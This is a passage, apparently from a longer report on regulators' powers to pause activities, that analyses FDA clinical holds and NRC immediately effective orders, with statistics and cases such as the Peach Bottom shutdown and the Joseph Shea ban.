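The DEA investigators had to build a case against people who already had the right to handle controlled drugs. An FDA reviewer with doubts about a drug trial starts from a stronger position, because US law forbids shipping an unapproved drug across state lines. Under the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, a sponsor (usually a drug company, sometimes a hospital or a single academic) may ship the drug for use in trials once it has filed an investigational new drug application, or IND, and the IND is in effect.

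After filing, the sponsor must wait. If the FDA does nothing for 30 days, the IND takes effect and the trial may start. If the FDA objects, it issues a *clinical hold*, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. It can also issue a hold at any later time until the trial ends.

### From the first doubt to the written reasons

Two parts of the FDA issue most of these orders. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (the drug centre) handles ordinary medicines, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (the biologics centre) handles vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. In each, chemists, toxicologists and doctors review the application and make a recommendation, and a division director decides. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the drug centre's staff manual, forbids directors to delegate the decision any further. A team leader who disagrees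 with a reviewer must file a separate written review, so anyone who later examines the decision can see what they disagreed about.

The FDA must try to resolve the matter with the sponsor before issuing a hold, unless patients face "immediate and serious risk". The rule sets no minimum effort. While the FDA was drafting it in 1987, one commenter pointed out that a single attempt to telephone would count, and asked for 48 hours' notice of safety holds and longer notice of all others. Another asked that holds unrelated to patients' safety or rights take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a hearing.

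The FDA refused both requests in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. It said that reviewers have only 30 days before a trial may start, and that a sponsor can then change the trial substantially without telling the agency in advance. It added that the right amount of notice depends on how imminent the hazard is and who is available to talk. These are good reasons to reject a hearing before the hold, but weaker reasons to reject the 48-hour request, which would have used only two days of the FDA's review.

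The FDA may impose the hold by telephone. It must say at once which studies the hold covers and briefly why, and it must send a written explanation within 30 days. It first proposed 15 days, but decided that this might be too short to write a complete explanation. A sponsor can therefore spend a month under a hold knowing only the brief reasons given on the call, and may have little chance to dispute them during that time. FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023), the biologics centre's manual, lets staff who could announce a hold only by email or fax arrange a call afterwards to clarify the reasons, but the sponsor may not use the call to dispute them.

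### What the hold stops

A *full* hold stops every trial under the IND. A *partial* hold stops only some of the work, such as one of several trials, the work at one hospital, or the higher doses in a trial that may continue at lower ones. The FDA can also let current trials continue but bar new ones until the sponsor fixes a problem.

If a proposed trial is on hold, nobody may receive the drug. If a trial is already running, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the sponsor may not give the drug to new patients and should take current patients off it unless the FDA specifically lets them continue for their safety. The exception matters because stopping can also be dangerous, since a patient whose tumour is shrinking may have no other treatment to go back to. The US National Institutes of Health advises sponsors, in *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, to find out immediately whether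 enrolled patients can keep taking the drug.

In a trial of lorigerlimab, a cancer drug from MacroGenics, the FDA barred new patients but let current ones continue. It imposed this partial hold after four patients with gynaecological cancers had serious safety events and one of them died from the treatment. According to CancerNetwork's *FDA issues partial clinical hold on lorigerlimab trial in gynecologic cancers*, MacroGenics had already stopped enrolling patients and told the FDA.

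MacroGenics, like the maker of DCPA, had already stopped voluntarily, but under the hold it needs the FDA's agreement to resume enrolment. The biologics centre's manual lets staff skip the usual discussion if the sponsor has already halted a trial for safety reasons and is investigating.

### The grounds for a hold

The permitted grounds depend on the stage of testing. Phase 1 trials are the first tests in people and mainly examine safety and dose. Phase 2 and 3 trials are usually larger and test whether the drug works. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial if it finds any of the following:

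- The trial exposes or would expose people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators (the doctors running the trial) lack the training and experience to do so.
- The investigator brochure, which tells those doctors what is known about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The IND does not contain enough of the required information to assess the risks.
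- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the sponsor has excluded men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. There are exceptions, for example if a parallel trial admits them.

All five grounds for holding a Phase 1 trial also apply to Phase 2 and 3 trials, which the FDA may also hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Some companies objected in 1987 that the FDA should not stop a trial merely because it was bad science. The agency answered that a trial that cannot produce a useful result exposes patients to risk for nothing. It chose the word "clearly" to put a substantial burden on itself, and it left Phase 1 designs to the sponsor to avoid discouraging early research.

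The FDA has further grounds for stopping studies that are not designed to be adequate and well controlled, such as one that gives everyone the drug, with no comparison group. It may stop such a study if there is reasonable evidence that the study is drawing patients away from a better one, if there is too little of the drug for both, or if another drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk. The study might be safe for the people in it but still harm future patients by making them wait longer for a reliable answer.

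The safety ground for a hold is looser than the triggers for pesticides or mines. The FDA must consider how bad the harm would be, and the word "unreasonable" lets it accept a risk for dying patients that it would not accept for healthy volunteers. But the ground does not specify how sure the agency must be or how soon the harm must be expected. Immediacy affects only whether the FDA must talk to the sponsor first. Omitting an immediacy requirement is easier to defend for a trial than for a pesticide, because a trial's sponsor has usually planned when the first patient will take the drug, and the FDA can act before then.

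### When the evidence is missing

Insufficient information is the ground for a hold that differs most from the other pause powers. Suppose a sponsor wants to give volunteers a new drug every day for a month, but has given it to animals for only a week. There may be no sign that the last three weeks would be dangerous. EPA would need some evidence of harm to suspend a pesticide, but the FDA can hold the trial because the animal data do not cover those weeks. The sponsor has the burden of producing evidence, and if it submits none, the trial cannot go ahead.

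This makes sense because the sponsor has the drug and can run the missing study, whereas the FDA could only guess at the result. It also gives the sponsor a reason to look for dangers, because the FDA will hold the trial if the sponsor doesn't. If a regulator can stop a company only on evidence of danger, the company may prefer not to look for any.

The risk is that a cautious reviewer can always think of one more study. The rule provides some protection, since a hold for missing information can only concern information that the regulations already require in an IND. The drug centre also tells reviewers not to demand what a company would need to market the drug. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official now in private practice as a lawyer, believes the agency demands it anyway. He told Pink Sheet, in *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), that reviewers start asking questions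 on about day 29, and that the sponsor ends up producing a small version of a marketing application just to run more tests.

Missing material explains many holds. FDA researchers read the hold letters for all 125 first-time applications that the drug centre received in fiscal year 2013 and put on hold within 30 days. Many letters gave several reasons. Product quality was a reason in 60 letters, and in 22 of those the sponsor had left out proper certificates of analysis, the laboratory reports that show what a batch of the drug contains. Seven applications lacked most or all of the manufacturing section. Clinical problems were a reason in 67 letters. In 62 of these, the plans lacked safeguards, such as rules for when to stop giving a patient the drug, but nobody had seen the drug harm a person. The other five involved a known danger that the sponsor had failed to address.

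NIH, citing FDA research, tells sponsors that product quality is the most common reason for a hold. In these letters, clinical problems slightly outnumbered product quality problems, 67 to 60, so sponsors should probably take equal care over both.

Animal studies were a reason in 39 cases. In most of these, the studies were inadequate or too few, but in about a third, animals had shown toxic effects that ruled out giving the drug to people. A sponsor can fix some problems quickly, such as a missing certificate, but it may never be able to explain away a toxic effect.

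### Suspected misconduct

A doctor running a trial may falsify safety data, fail to report a life-threatening reaction, or enrol patients whose other illnesses make the drug especially dangerous. The FDA can bar such a doctor from future trials, but only after offering a hearing. The process generally takes many months or years, and the doctor can keep treating trial patients until it ends.

FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004) explains when the agency may put a trial on hold because it suspects misconduct by a doctor running it. The FDA considers how serious the suspected violation is for patients and how certain the agency is that it happened. "Preliminary" evidence can justify a hold while the FDA investigates, provided the evidence is "credible" and suggests that patients may be at substantial risk. A tip from a hospital's ethics board could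 be enough, even before any inspection, but poor record-keeping probably would not be, at least early on. Once the FDA has enough evidence to begin disqualifying the doctor, it strongly presumes that patients are at risk.

The guidance is not binding, and the FDA expected to use such holds infrequently. Under it, the agency need not find misconduct or any violation before it imposes a hold, because the test is whether patients are in danger. The pairing of "preliminary" with "credible" is useful for someone drafting a pause power, because it lets the regulator act before its investigation is complete but not on a rumour.

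The sponsor can get the hold lifted by showing that patients are now safe, for instance by replacing the doctor. This is quick and sensible for patients but less fair to the doctor, who may be innocent. The FDA addresses the hold to the sponsor, and the rule on holds gives only the sponsor a right to ask for reconsideration. A sponsor in a hurry has good reason to replace the doctor rather than defend them.

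### Answering the hold

To get a hold lifted, the sponsor must ask in writing and send a *complete response*, which addresses every problem in the FDA's letter. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to lift the hold or keep it, in whole or in part, and to give its reasons. Under the drug centre's definition, a response can be complete even if it does not resolve the problems, in which case the hold continues. The FDA may also keep the hold if the response reveals a new problem.

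The 30 days start only when the sponsor has submitted a complete response. Since 2018, the drug centre has promised to tell a sponsor within 14 days if its response is incomplete, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). The biologics centre allows itself 30 days, so a gene-therapy company that overlooks one item in the letter could wait a month before learning that the FDA has not begun its formal review.

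If the FDA misses its own deadline, the hold remains. The sponsor may not resume until the agency has told it that it can.

Delay by the FDA therefore helps the sponsor during the first 30 days, because the trial may start if the agency does nothing, but once there is a hold, delay keeps the trial stopped. Under the surface-mining statute in *Hodel*, by contrast, delay by the regulator could end an order to stop mining.

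The FDA's arrangement is safer for patients, since a trial does not restart just because an official failed to act in time. But a reviewer who still has questions on day 29 must either let the trial start or impose a hold, because the rule does not offer a short extension. Reviewers probably impose some holds just to get more time. A regulator that wants fewer such holds could allow itself one short extension, with stated reasons.

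### Termination

If a hold covers all of an IND's trials for a year or more, the FDA may move the IND to inactive status after giving the sponsor notice and a chance to respond. If the IND stays inactive for five years, the FDA may terminate it. The sponsor must then close all its trials and recall or otherwise deal with any unused drug. A sponsor that never satisfies the FDA can therefore lose its IND even if the agency never proves the drug unsafe.

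Termination ordinarily takes much longer than a hold and gives the sponsor more protection. Under eCFR's *Termination*, the FDA must first propose termination in writing and give the sponsor 30 days to explain or correct the problem. If the FDA rejects the sponsor's answer, it must say why and offer a hearing, which the sponsor has 10 days to request. The FDA generally tries informal discussion or a clinical hold before proposing termination.

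In an emergency, the FDA can terminate an IND immediately and conduct the hearing afterwards. The danger to people's health must be "immediate and substantial", and the director of the drug or biologics centre must sign the notice, whereas a division director can impose a hold. These stricter conditions are appropriate for an order that ends the IND, but the FDA seldom has much reason to use this power, because a hold stops the drug just as quickly and requires less proof.

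### Appeals and the courts

A sponsor that thinks a hold is wrong must first raise the matter with the officials responsible for it. If that fails, the sponsor can ask for an informal meeting with them and their supervisors, and can suggest outside scientists for the FDA to invite, though the agency decides whether to invite them. The FDA may also refer a major scientific question to one of its standing advisory committees, but the sponsor can't require it to. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints, such as a late reply or a failure to schedule a meeting.

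The FDA had tried a more formal appeal system before 1987. Companies complained that it was too elaborate for small disputes and too rigid for large scientific ones, and the FDA found that in more than a year, sponsors had rarely used it successfully. The FDA took this as a sign that the procedure was faulty, but it could also mean that the agency was usually right or was reluctant to overrule its own staff.

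A sponsor has no right at any stage to put its case to someone outside the FDA, short of going to court. It could try to rely on *Barry v. Barchi*, in which the Supreme Court required a prompt hearing after a suspension, but it would have to show that it had a property interest at stake. This would probably be difficult if the trial had never begun, since the sponsor would be asking for an exemption it did not yet have. It should be easier if the FDA had already allowed the trial to run.

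Lawsuits over holds seem to be rare. Pink Sheet's survey of recent holds includes one, which the gene-therapy company Regenxbio filed in November 2019. Regenxbio asked a federal court in Washington to set aside two holds on an eye treatment, one partial and one full, arguing that the FDA had acted without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020. The lawsuit may have sped up the decision, or the company may have answered the agency's questions through the usual process.

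Most sponsors have good reasons not to sue over a hold. Answering the FDA's letter is often faster than litigation. A judge would usually consider only whether the FDA had explained its decision adequately, so a sponsor could win and then receive the same hold with a better explanation. The sponsor will also need the FDA's approval to sell the drug. The small number of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that sponsors think their holds were justified.

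### How often the FDA issues a hold

The fiscal-2013 study has the best figures because it covered every first-time application to the drug centre, including those that never made the news. The FDA held 125 of the 1,410 applications (8.9%) during the first 30 days. The rate was 11.8% for drugs against rare diseases and 8.3% for the rest. The study left out everything at the biologics centre, as well as holds on trials that were already running, which are the holds that interrupt patients' treatment.

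Another FDA study found a similar rate for cancer drugs. Among 956 products whose sponsors applied between 2014 and 2017, the FDA put 75 (7.8%) on hold. A Medscape article, reposted by Awesome Capital as *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), reports that two-thirds of these holds came before a Phase 1 trial had begun. Holds were most common for drugs not yet tested in people and for companies with little trial experience.

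Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues looked only at manufacturing problems in *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*. They searched the drug centre's quality reviews from June 2016 to June 2021 and classified the problems in 358 applications on hold, 147 from companies and 211 from researchers. Their summary describes the method but not which problems were most common. The drug centre receives about 1,500 first-time applications a year, or 7,500 over five years, so the 358 were probably just under 5% of the total. In 2013 the share with a quality-related hold was 4.3%. The summary also mentions "over 1000" applications, but that is probably not the number the FDA received.

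The yearly totals are larger because they cover more than new applications. Pink Sheet obtained the biologics centre's figures through a freedom-of-information request. The Wall Street Journal reviewed data from across the agency, and Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023) summarises the Journal's findings.

| Count | Earlier years | 2022 |
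|---|---|---|
| Drug centre (fiscal years) | 198 in 2012; 234 in 2018 | 380 (259 full, 121 partial) |
| Biologics centre, cell and gene therapies | 147 in 2018 | 70 |
| Biologics centre, other products | 95 in 2020 | 45 |
| Wall Street Journal, whole agency | average of 557 in 2012–2016 and 664 in 2017–2021 | 747 by mid-December |

The centres' totals for 2022 add up to 495, about 250 fewer than the Journal's, probably because the Journal and the centres counted different things. One hold can cover several trials under the same IND, so a count of trials would be higher than a count of orders. The Journal may also have counted a hold again each time the FDA changed or renewed it. The drug centre's fiscal year starts in October, but a three-month difference could hardly account for so many holds. There also seems to have been a large gap in 2018, when the two centres issued at most 476 holds,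 even if we assume that the biologics centre's "other products" were already at their 2020 peak. The Journal's average for that period was 664. Without the Journal's definitions, these explanations are guesses, and the two sets of figures can't reliably be combined in one trend.

The Journal also found that holds rose by 66% from 2014 to 2021 while applications rose by 43%, so growth in applications explains most of the increase. Holds per application rose by about 16%, possibly because the FDA became stricter, the drugs became riskier, or more of the sponsors were beginners.

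Outsiders cannot easily track holds, because neither the FDA nor the sponsor has to announce them. Publicly traded companies usually do so for their investors' benefit. One study of cell and gene therapies found only 33 announced holds from 2020 to 2022, although the FDA's biologics centre issued 70 for such products in 2022 alone. In 2017 Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, and colleagues proposed that the agency disclose each hold and publish a summary of its reasons within 10 days of imposing or lifting it. That would help doctors testing similar drugs, who may otherwise never learn why a rival's trial stopped.

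### How long holds last

Of the 125 applications in the fiscal-2013 study, 64 came off hold within a year, after a median of 111 days (range 32 to 341). That median leaves out the other 61, which were still on hold after a year or which the sponsor had withdrawn. Because only just over half of the holds ended within the year, the median for all 125 must be close to 341 days. A sponsor planning its budget should allow for most of a year.

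The study doesn't show how many holds the FDA never lifts, because the researchers followed the applications for only a year. According to the FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*, an interview about the research, 76% of applications for rare-disease drugs became active within the year, compared with 45% of the others. The rare-disease figure is based on only 25 applications, 19 of which became active.

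Holds that companies announce appear to be shorter and more likely to be lifted. In the study of 33 cell and gene therapy holds, the FDA had lifted 80% by the end of the research, after an average of 6.2 months, though some lasted more than 19 months. For at least half of the lifted holds, the sponsor had to change the trial plan. Among cancer drugs, announced holds for toxic effects took a median of 74 days to resolve. Companies that announce holds tend to be larger and to have a trial already running, so they may be better at responding to the FDA than an academic filing a first application. Announcing a hold also has a financial cost, since share prices in the cell and gene therapy study fell after a hold and generally did not recover when the FDA lifted it.

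The hold on lacutamab, a lymphoma drug from the French company Innate Pharma, shows the process from start to finish. In October 2023 a patient died of a rare and extreme immune reaction, and nobody yet knew whether the drug was responsible. The FDA stopped new enrolment in the company's trials for two kinds of lymphoma. Patients who were already benefiting could continue if they gave their consent again. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2024. Innate said that it and the agency had concluded the drug did not cause the death.

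The October order was reasonable, even though in hindsight the three-month halt prevented nothing. One unexplained death is weak evidence, but another could have followed within weeks, and the FDA limited the downside of the halt by letting patients who were doing well stay on the drug. If the agency had waited until it knew the cause, the trial would have kept enrolling people while the risk was most uncertain.

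The FDA lifts a hold when the sponsor has satisfied it on the points it raised, which does not prove that the drug is safe. In January 2022 the FDA imposed a partial hold on trials that combined magrolimab, a blood-cancer drug from Gilead, with an older medicine, and it lifted the hold that April. Two years later Gilead found that a magrolimab combination did not work and that patients taking it had a higher risk of death. The FDA put the blood-cancer trials on hold again, and Gilead abandoned the drug for those diseases.

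### Holds that a telephone call might have avoided

In March 2023 Brett Guthrie, chair of the health subcommittee in the House of Representatives, and Anna Eshoo, its senior Democrat, wrote to Peter Marks, who ran the biologics centre. They were concerned about reports that holds were increasing, and said the centre seemed to be holding some trials of cell and gene therapies over problems it could have settled by talking to the sponsor.

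Holds on cell and gene therapies had fallen by half since 2018, so their letter was wrong about the increase, at least for these products. Holds at the drug centre, which the letter did not address, had reached a 12-year high.

Their other complaint is more persuasive. The FDA must already try to settle problems by discussion, but judging by the 2013 letters, this does not always work. Missing certificates of analysis contributed to 22 of the 125 holds. A sponsor that has a certificate can email it the same day, yet every hold in the study lasted at least 32 days. Some of those sponsors may have had no certificate to send, and others had further problems that would have led to a hold anyway. But a telephone call in the second week of the review could probably have prevented at least one of the 22 holds.

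Marks blamed the number of holds on the growth in trials, inexperienced sponsors, and applications that lacked key information, and said his own staff's workload was also a factor. This explanation is fair, but the point about workload partly supports the complaint, since a reviewer with too many applications may not notice missing information until it is too late to discuss it. At a scientific meeting that May, he said the centre would look for "more mutually agreeable ways" to handle some of these issues, and that some of its other offices had procedures worth copying.

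The biologics centre revised its manual in December 2023. Staff now aim to send the sponsor their questions by day 21, which leaves nine days for the sponsor to answer and the FDA to read the reply. They do this only "as resources allow", so the questions may come later when reviewers are busy. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that Congress created to support the FDA's work, has since proposed a broader change that would make the amount of information in an IND depend on the trial's risk. Sponsors of low-risk trials would then submit fewer documents and be less likely to leave one out.

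## How the NRC orders a licensee to stop at once

A drug company that disputes a clinical hold can appeal outside the FDA only to a court. The NRC licenses nuclear power stations, as well as many hospitals, laboratories and factories that use radioactive material. It goes further than the FDA by giving the recipient of a pause order an early ruling from judges who had no part in issuing it. But the judges work for the NRC, and a ruling in its favour does not by itself release the recipient from the order.

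Section 2.202 of the NRC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure. The NRC's staff investigates and normally issues the orders. Up to five commissioners run the agency and make its final decisions. A presiding officer, usually a three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, makes the early ruling. Board members come from a panel of lawyers, physicists, engineers and other specialists, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*, the agency's published decisions.

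### From the order to the first ruling

1. **Order.** The staff serves a document that alleges violations, or describes "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that justify acting. It must say what action the NRC is taking, when the order takes effect and what issues a hearing would decide.
2. **Immediate effect.** The order may bind at once if the NRC finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was wilful. The order must give reasons.
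3. **Answer.** The recipient has 20 days, unless the order sets a different period, to admit or deny each allegation under oath. It may also demand a hearing.
4. **Motion.** With the answer or earlier, the recipient may ask the board to set aside the order's immediate effect. It must give specific reasons and attach affidavits or other evidence.
5. **Reply.** The staff has five days to respond.
6. **Ruling.** The board must decide "expeditiously". If it upholds the immediate effect, that is the agency's final decision on the point. If it sets the immediate effect aside, the ruling goes to the commissioners and changes nothing until they act.

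The board may not suspend the order, even while it considers the motion. If the board denies the motion, the recipient at least has a final decision, which it can probably challenge in court. A recipient who wins must still wait for the commissioners to act, and the rule sets them no deadline.

When the board rules on the motion, it decides only whether the order should bind the licensee before the hearing. The hearing on whether the order was justified comes later, and the board can postpone it for good cause. *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), the NRC proposal that introduced the motion, gives the example of a criminal investigation that an early hearing might damage. The proposal allowed no such delay for the motion, which the NRC expected boards to decide within 15 days of receiving it.

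A recipient may instead consent to the order, but it then gives up the hearing and any later challenge to what it agreed to.

### What counts as adequate evidence

The staff needs "adequate evidence", a phrase that the FRONTIER Act bill borrows for AI, to keep an order immediately effective. In its proposal, the NRC defined this as reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the charges are true or that the action is necessary. The NRC took the standard from cases in which courts let agencies suspend companies from bidding for government contracts without a full hearing, and compared it to probable cause.

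As explained in the proposal, this standard strongly favours the staff. An affidavit from one knowledgeable NRC official can be enough, even if the official did not see the events. The board should not weigh the staff's evidence against the recipient's, and it should draw every inference in the staff's favour.

Suppose an inspector swears that a hospital technician told her about a broken alarm on a radiation machine. The hospital replies with sworn statements from three employees who say the alarm works. Under the 1990 approach, the hospital would probably lose, because the board would not ask which side had the better witnesses. The hospital would do better to show a gap in the staff's evidence, for example by proving that it had dismantled the machine a month before the order, so the machine could not endanger anyone.

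This approach limits how much the split burden helps a recipient. Once the recipient has produced some evidence, the staff must persuade the board, but the board reads the evidence in the staff's favour.

The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) quotes the test as a licensing board restated it in 2005, in a case about a company called Safety Light. The staff needs "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant) evidence" that the licensee violated a requirement, and that the violation was wilful or poses a risk requiring immediate action. "Not preponderant" means that the staff need not show that its case is more likely true than not.

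The 2005 restatement of the test is flawed because it requires a violation. The regulation also allows an order based on hazardous conditions alone, and the 1990 proposal expressly mentioned cases in which "no violation may be involved". A board that applied the restatement literally would have to set aside the immediate effect of an order against a reactor that was dangerous but complied with every rule. The regulation's own wording is safer to copy because it requires adequate evidence to support "the grounds for" the order, whatever they are.

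### How the rule changed

The NRC and its predecessor have had a rule allowing immediately effective orders since 1962. Until 1991 the rules allowed orders only against licensees, which were usually companies. That year the NRC extended the rules to unlicensed people, such as a plant's managers, whose deliberate misconduct causes a licensee to break the rules. In 1992 it adopted the early motion. It acknowledged that someone could lose their job because of an order before the case was over, but held that public health and safety came first.

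The next amendment grew out of a case against David Geisen, a former employee at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. On January 4, 2006, the NRC barred him from the nuclear industry for five years, effective immediately. It accused him of helping to submit information about the plant that he knew was incomplete or inaccurate. A jury later convicted him of making false statements to the NRC, but it did not say whether he knew they were false or had deliberately avoided finding out.

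The distinction mattered because the NRC's rule on deliberate misconduct required actual knowledge, so the licensing board could not treat Geisen's conviction as proof. The board decided the case in his favour in August 2009, after more than three and a half years of his five-year ban had passed.

Geisen never challenged the ban's immediate effect, but Judge Farrar, one of the judges in his case, pointed out that the rule seemed to make the recipient of an order prove within 20 days that the evidence was inadequate. The NRC addressed this in 2015 by amending the rule to state that the staff bears the burden of persuasion. It also confirmed that a board may hear live witnesses and allow cross-examination if that would help it decide. But a recipient cannot use subpoenas or discovery to obtain the staff's documents for this purpose, so it may have to cross-examine an investigator without having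 seen the whole file.

The NRC had also proposed to treat "deliberate ignorance" as misconduct. Five of the six commenters objected that it would be hard to distinguish from carelessness, and the agency dropped the proposal. The staff therefore still had to show an individual's actual knowledge.

The latest amendment to § 2.202, in March 2026, was minor and added references to part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors. As of July 9, 2026, the adequate-evidence standard, the split burden and the ban on stays had not changed since the 2015 amendment. They may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months.

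### Sheffield and Peach Bottom

In 1979 the commissioners upheld an immediately effective order against the Nuclear Engineering Company, which had abandoned its burial ground for low-level radioactive waste near Sheffield, Illinois. On March 8 the company announced that it was terminating its own licence, and it stopped work at the site. Inspectors who visited on March 9 and 16 found no guards, a fence in need of repair, sinkholes in the burial area and exposed waste in some of the sinkholes.

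On March 20 the NRC ordered the company to resume its duties immediately. This order required the company to act rather than pause, but the same rule governs both kinds of order. The company objected that the NRC had not alleged an immediate threat to health in the order.

In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1979), the commissioners held that they could order a licensee to stop at once without an immediate threat. Water could enter the trenches, become contaminated and carry radioactive material off the site, where nobody could recover it. A hidden condition that might cause harm later was enough if the harm could not be corrected. The test for surface mines is instead whether the harm would come before the problem was fixed.

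They also found the violation wilful, although the company believed it was within its rights. An NRC official had told the company on March 9 that it could not end the licence on its own, but it went ahead anyway. An Illinois court separately ordered the company to resume maintenance, which suggests that the NRC was not overreacting.

The commissioners asked only whether the official had abused his discretion. Today the staff would have to persuade a board that its evidence was adequate, but two inspections that found exposed waste would probably meet that test too.

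In the best-known order against a power station, the NRC shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania on March 31, 1987, because operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. Nothing in the reactors had broken, but on any shift something could break while an operator was asleep. The plant stayed shut for about two years while its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, changed its management and retrained its operators.

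Peach Bottom was a relatively easy case for a regulator, despite the long shutdown. Witnesses could establish that operators were asleep, without the engineering calculations needed to estimate how fast a crack is growing. The NRC did have to judge how much sleeping operators increased the risk of an accident, but few people would need a precise estimate to agree that operators should be awake.

### Joseph Shea

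Joseph Shea's case shows that the NRC staff can lose under the adequate-evidence standard, and that winning may do little for the recipient of the order.

Shea was a vice president of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company that operates nuclear plants. In March 2018 one of his managers, Erin Henderson, accused five employees of harassing her, including Beth Wetzel, who worked for her. Wetzel then wrote to Shea that Henderson used company procedures to punish people. Shea later put Wetzel on leave and had her dismissed.

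NRC rules forbid licensees to retaliate against workers for raising safety concerns, including concerns about a "chilled" workplace, where people are afraid to speak up. On August 24, 2020, the NRC staff barred Joseph Shea from NRC-licensed work for five years, effective immediately. In the published order, *In the Matter of Joseph Shea*, the staff accused him of deliberate misconduct.

The staff gave three main reasons for making the ban immediate: the issues were significant, Shea had broad influence at TVA, and he had acted deliberately. It also said it lacked reasonable assurance of public safety with Shea involved. None of this explains why the ban could not wait for a hearing. The investigation had ended in January, seven months before the order. But the rule lets the staff act immediately against a wilful violation without showing that harm is near, so the delay did not weaken the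 staff's case.

Shea asked the licensing board on September 22 to set aside the order's immediate effect. The board granted his motion on November 3, by two votes to one, in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Granting Motion to Set Aside the Immediate Effectiveness)* (2020).

The two judges in the majority said that deliberate misconduct required evidence that Shea knew dismissing Wetzel would put TVA in breach of the rules. He had consulted an internal review board that checked dismissals for retaliation, and it had concluded that TVA could dismiss her for legitimate reasons. TVA's lawyers had separately found that her accusations violated company policy and had recommended that she leave.

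The staff called these reviews "window dressing" for a decision Shea had already made. When the board asked for evidence, the staff's lawyer said it "will show" that the lawyers' investigation was not independent. The majority took this as an admission that the staff had not yet shown it. Under an earlier commission ruling, the staff can add evidence after it has issued an order, but it cannot issue an order in the hope of finding evidence later.

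Judge Froehlich, who dissented, thought the majority had asked for far too much evidence. The staff had submitted affidavits from two investigators and a report drawing on sworn statements from more than twenty people. The report concluded that deliberate misconduct was more likely than not, a higher standard than adequate evidence. Shea knew the rules against retaliation and knew about Wetzel's complaints, and she lost her job soon after making them. Froehlich thought the full hearing should decide what the two internal reviews proved about Shea's motives. He also worried that TVA's other employees might become less willing to report safety problems.

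The dissent is closer to the 1990 explanation of the standard. If a board must draw every inference in the staff's favour, it could infer from the timing and from Shea's seniority that he knew what he was doing. The majority said it was not weighing the evidence, but it took both internal reviews at face value, which in practice favoured Shea. Even so, the staff knew about the reviews when it issued the order and should have had an answer ready. Officials do not usually have to disprove every innocent explanation to show probable cause, but the staff's own exhibits contained this one.

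Shea remained banned after the ruling. He had already been under the ban for 71 days, and the commissioners did not issue their decision until January 15, 2021, another 73 days later. The board had taken 42 days to rule on his motion, though the NRC had generally expected a ruling within 15. TVA had moved him to a post that involved no NRC-licensed work, so he kept a job, but an engineer at a smaller company might not have.

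After the commissioners' decision, the staff withdrew its findings of deliberate misconduct. According to the NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*, the agency told TVA in a letter of February 4, 2021, that the staff was therefore reducing the severity of three related violations. The five-year ban, which had rested on the same accusation, had lost its basis in less than six months.

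The staff's case against TVA, which included a penalty of $606,942, lasted a little longer. On November 3, 2021, a board ruled for TVA on three of the four violations without a full hearing. The staff then withdrew the whole case, and the NRC's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) ended it on November 10. Pillsbury, the law firm that represented both Shea and TVA, reported in *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021) that the board held that an internal complaint, an investigation of it and reasonable paid leave are not in themselves retaliation. That ruling was on a point of law and did not settle what Shea had known, a question that never received a full hearing.

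### Counting the orders

The NRC publishes annual enforcement reports, but the number of orders in a year is not the number of pauses, because many orders are "confirmatory", meaning the licensee has already agreed to the terms, often after mediation. Including these orders would make the reversal rate look very low even if boards were setting aside a large share of contested orders.

A useful count would leave out orders the recipient agreed to and list individuals, users of radioactive material and reactors separately. Barring a manager from his profession is a different kind of interruption from shutting down a power station, and a combined total would mostly reflect whichever kind was more common. The count should also include how many recipients asked a board to set aside an order's immediate effect and how many succeeded.

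As with lawsuits over clinical holds, a small number of challenges would not show that recipients accepted the orders. Recipients who file the motion must supply affidavits at short notice, and winning does not release them immediately. Someone with limited money for lawyers might sensibly save it for the full hearing, as Geisen may have done.

### When the regulator refuses to act

People outside the NRC may also want it to shut down a plant that it would rather leave running. The leading early case began when the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, to shut down twenty nuclear power plants or make them run at lower power. They argued that nobody had shown that the plants' emergency cooling systems would work. These systems are meant to flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks and the normal cooling water escapes.

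The commission already had a general rule requiring "abundant" emergency cooling. It had adopted more detailed interim criteria, including a maximum temperature for the metal around the fuel, while it held long hearings on permanent ones. Nader's side relied on testimony from some experts at those hearings who criticised the interim criteria. The commission refused to shut the plants. It said that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, that the interim criteria provided it, and that no regulator could promise zero risk.

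The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Most of the witnesses, including the commission's independent safety advisers, had supported using the interim criteria, and the petitioners had stayed out of the proceedings that produced them. The court said that deferring to an agency on temporary relief was especially appropriate while the agency was still studying the problem.

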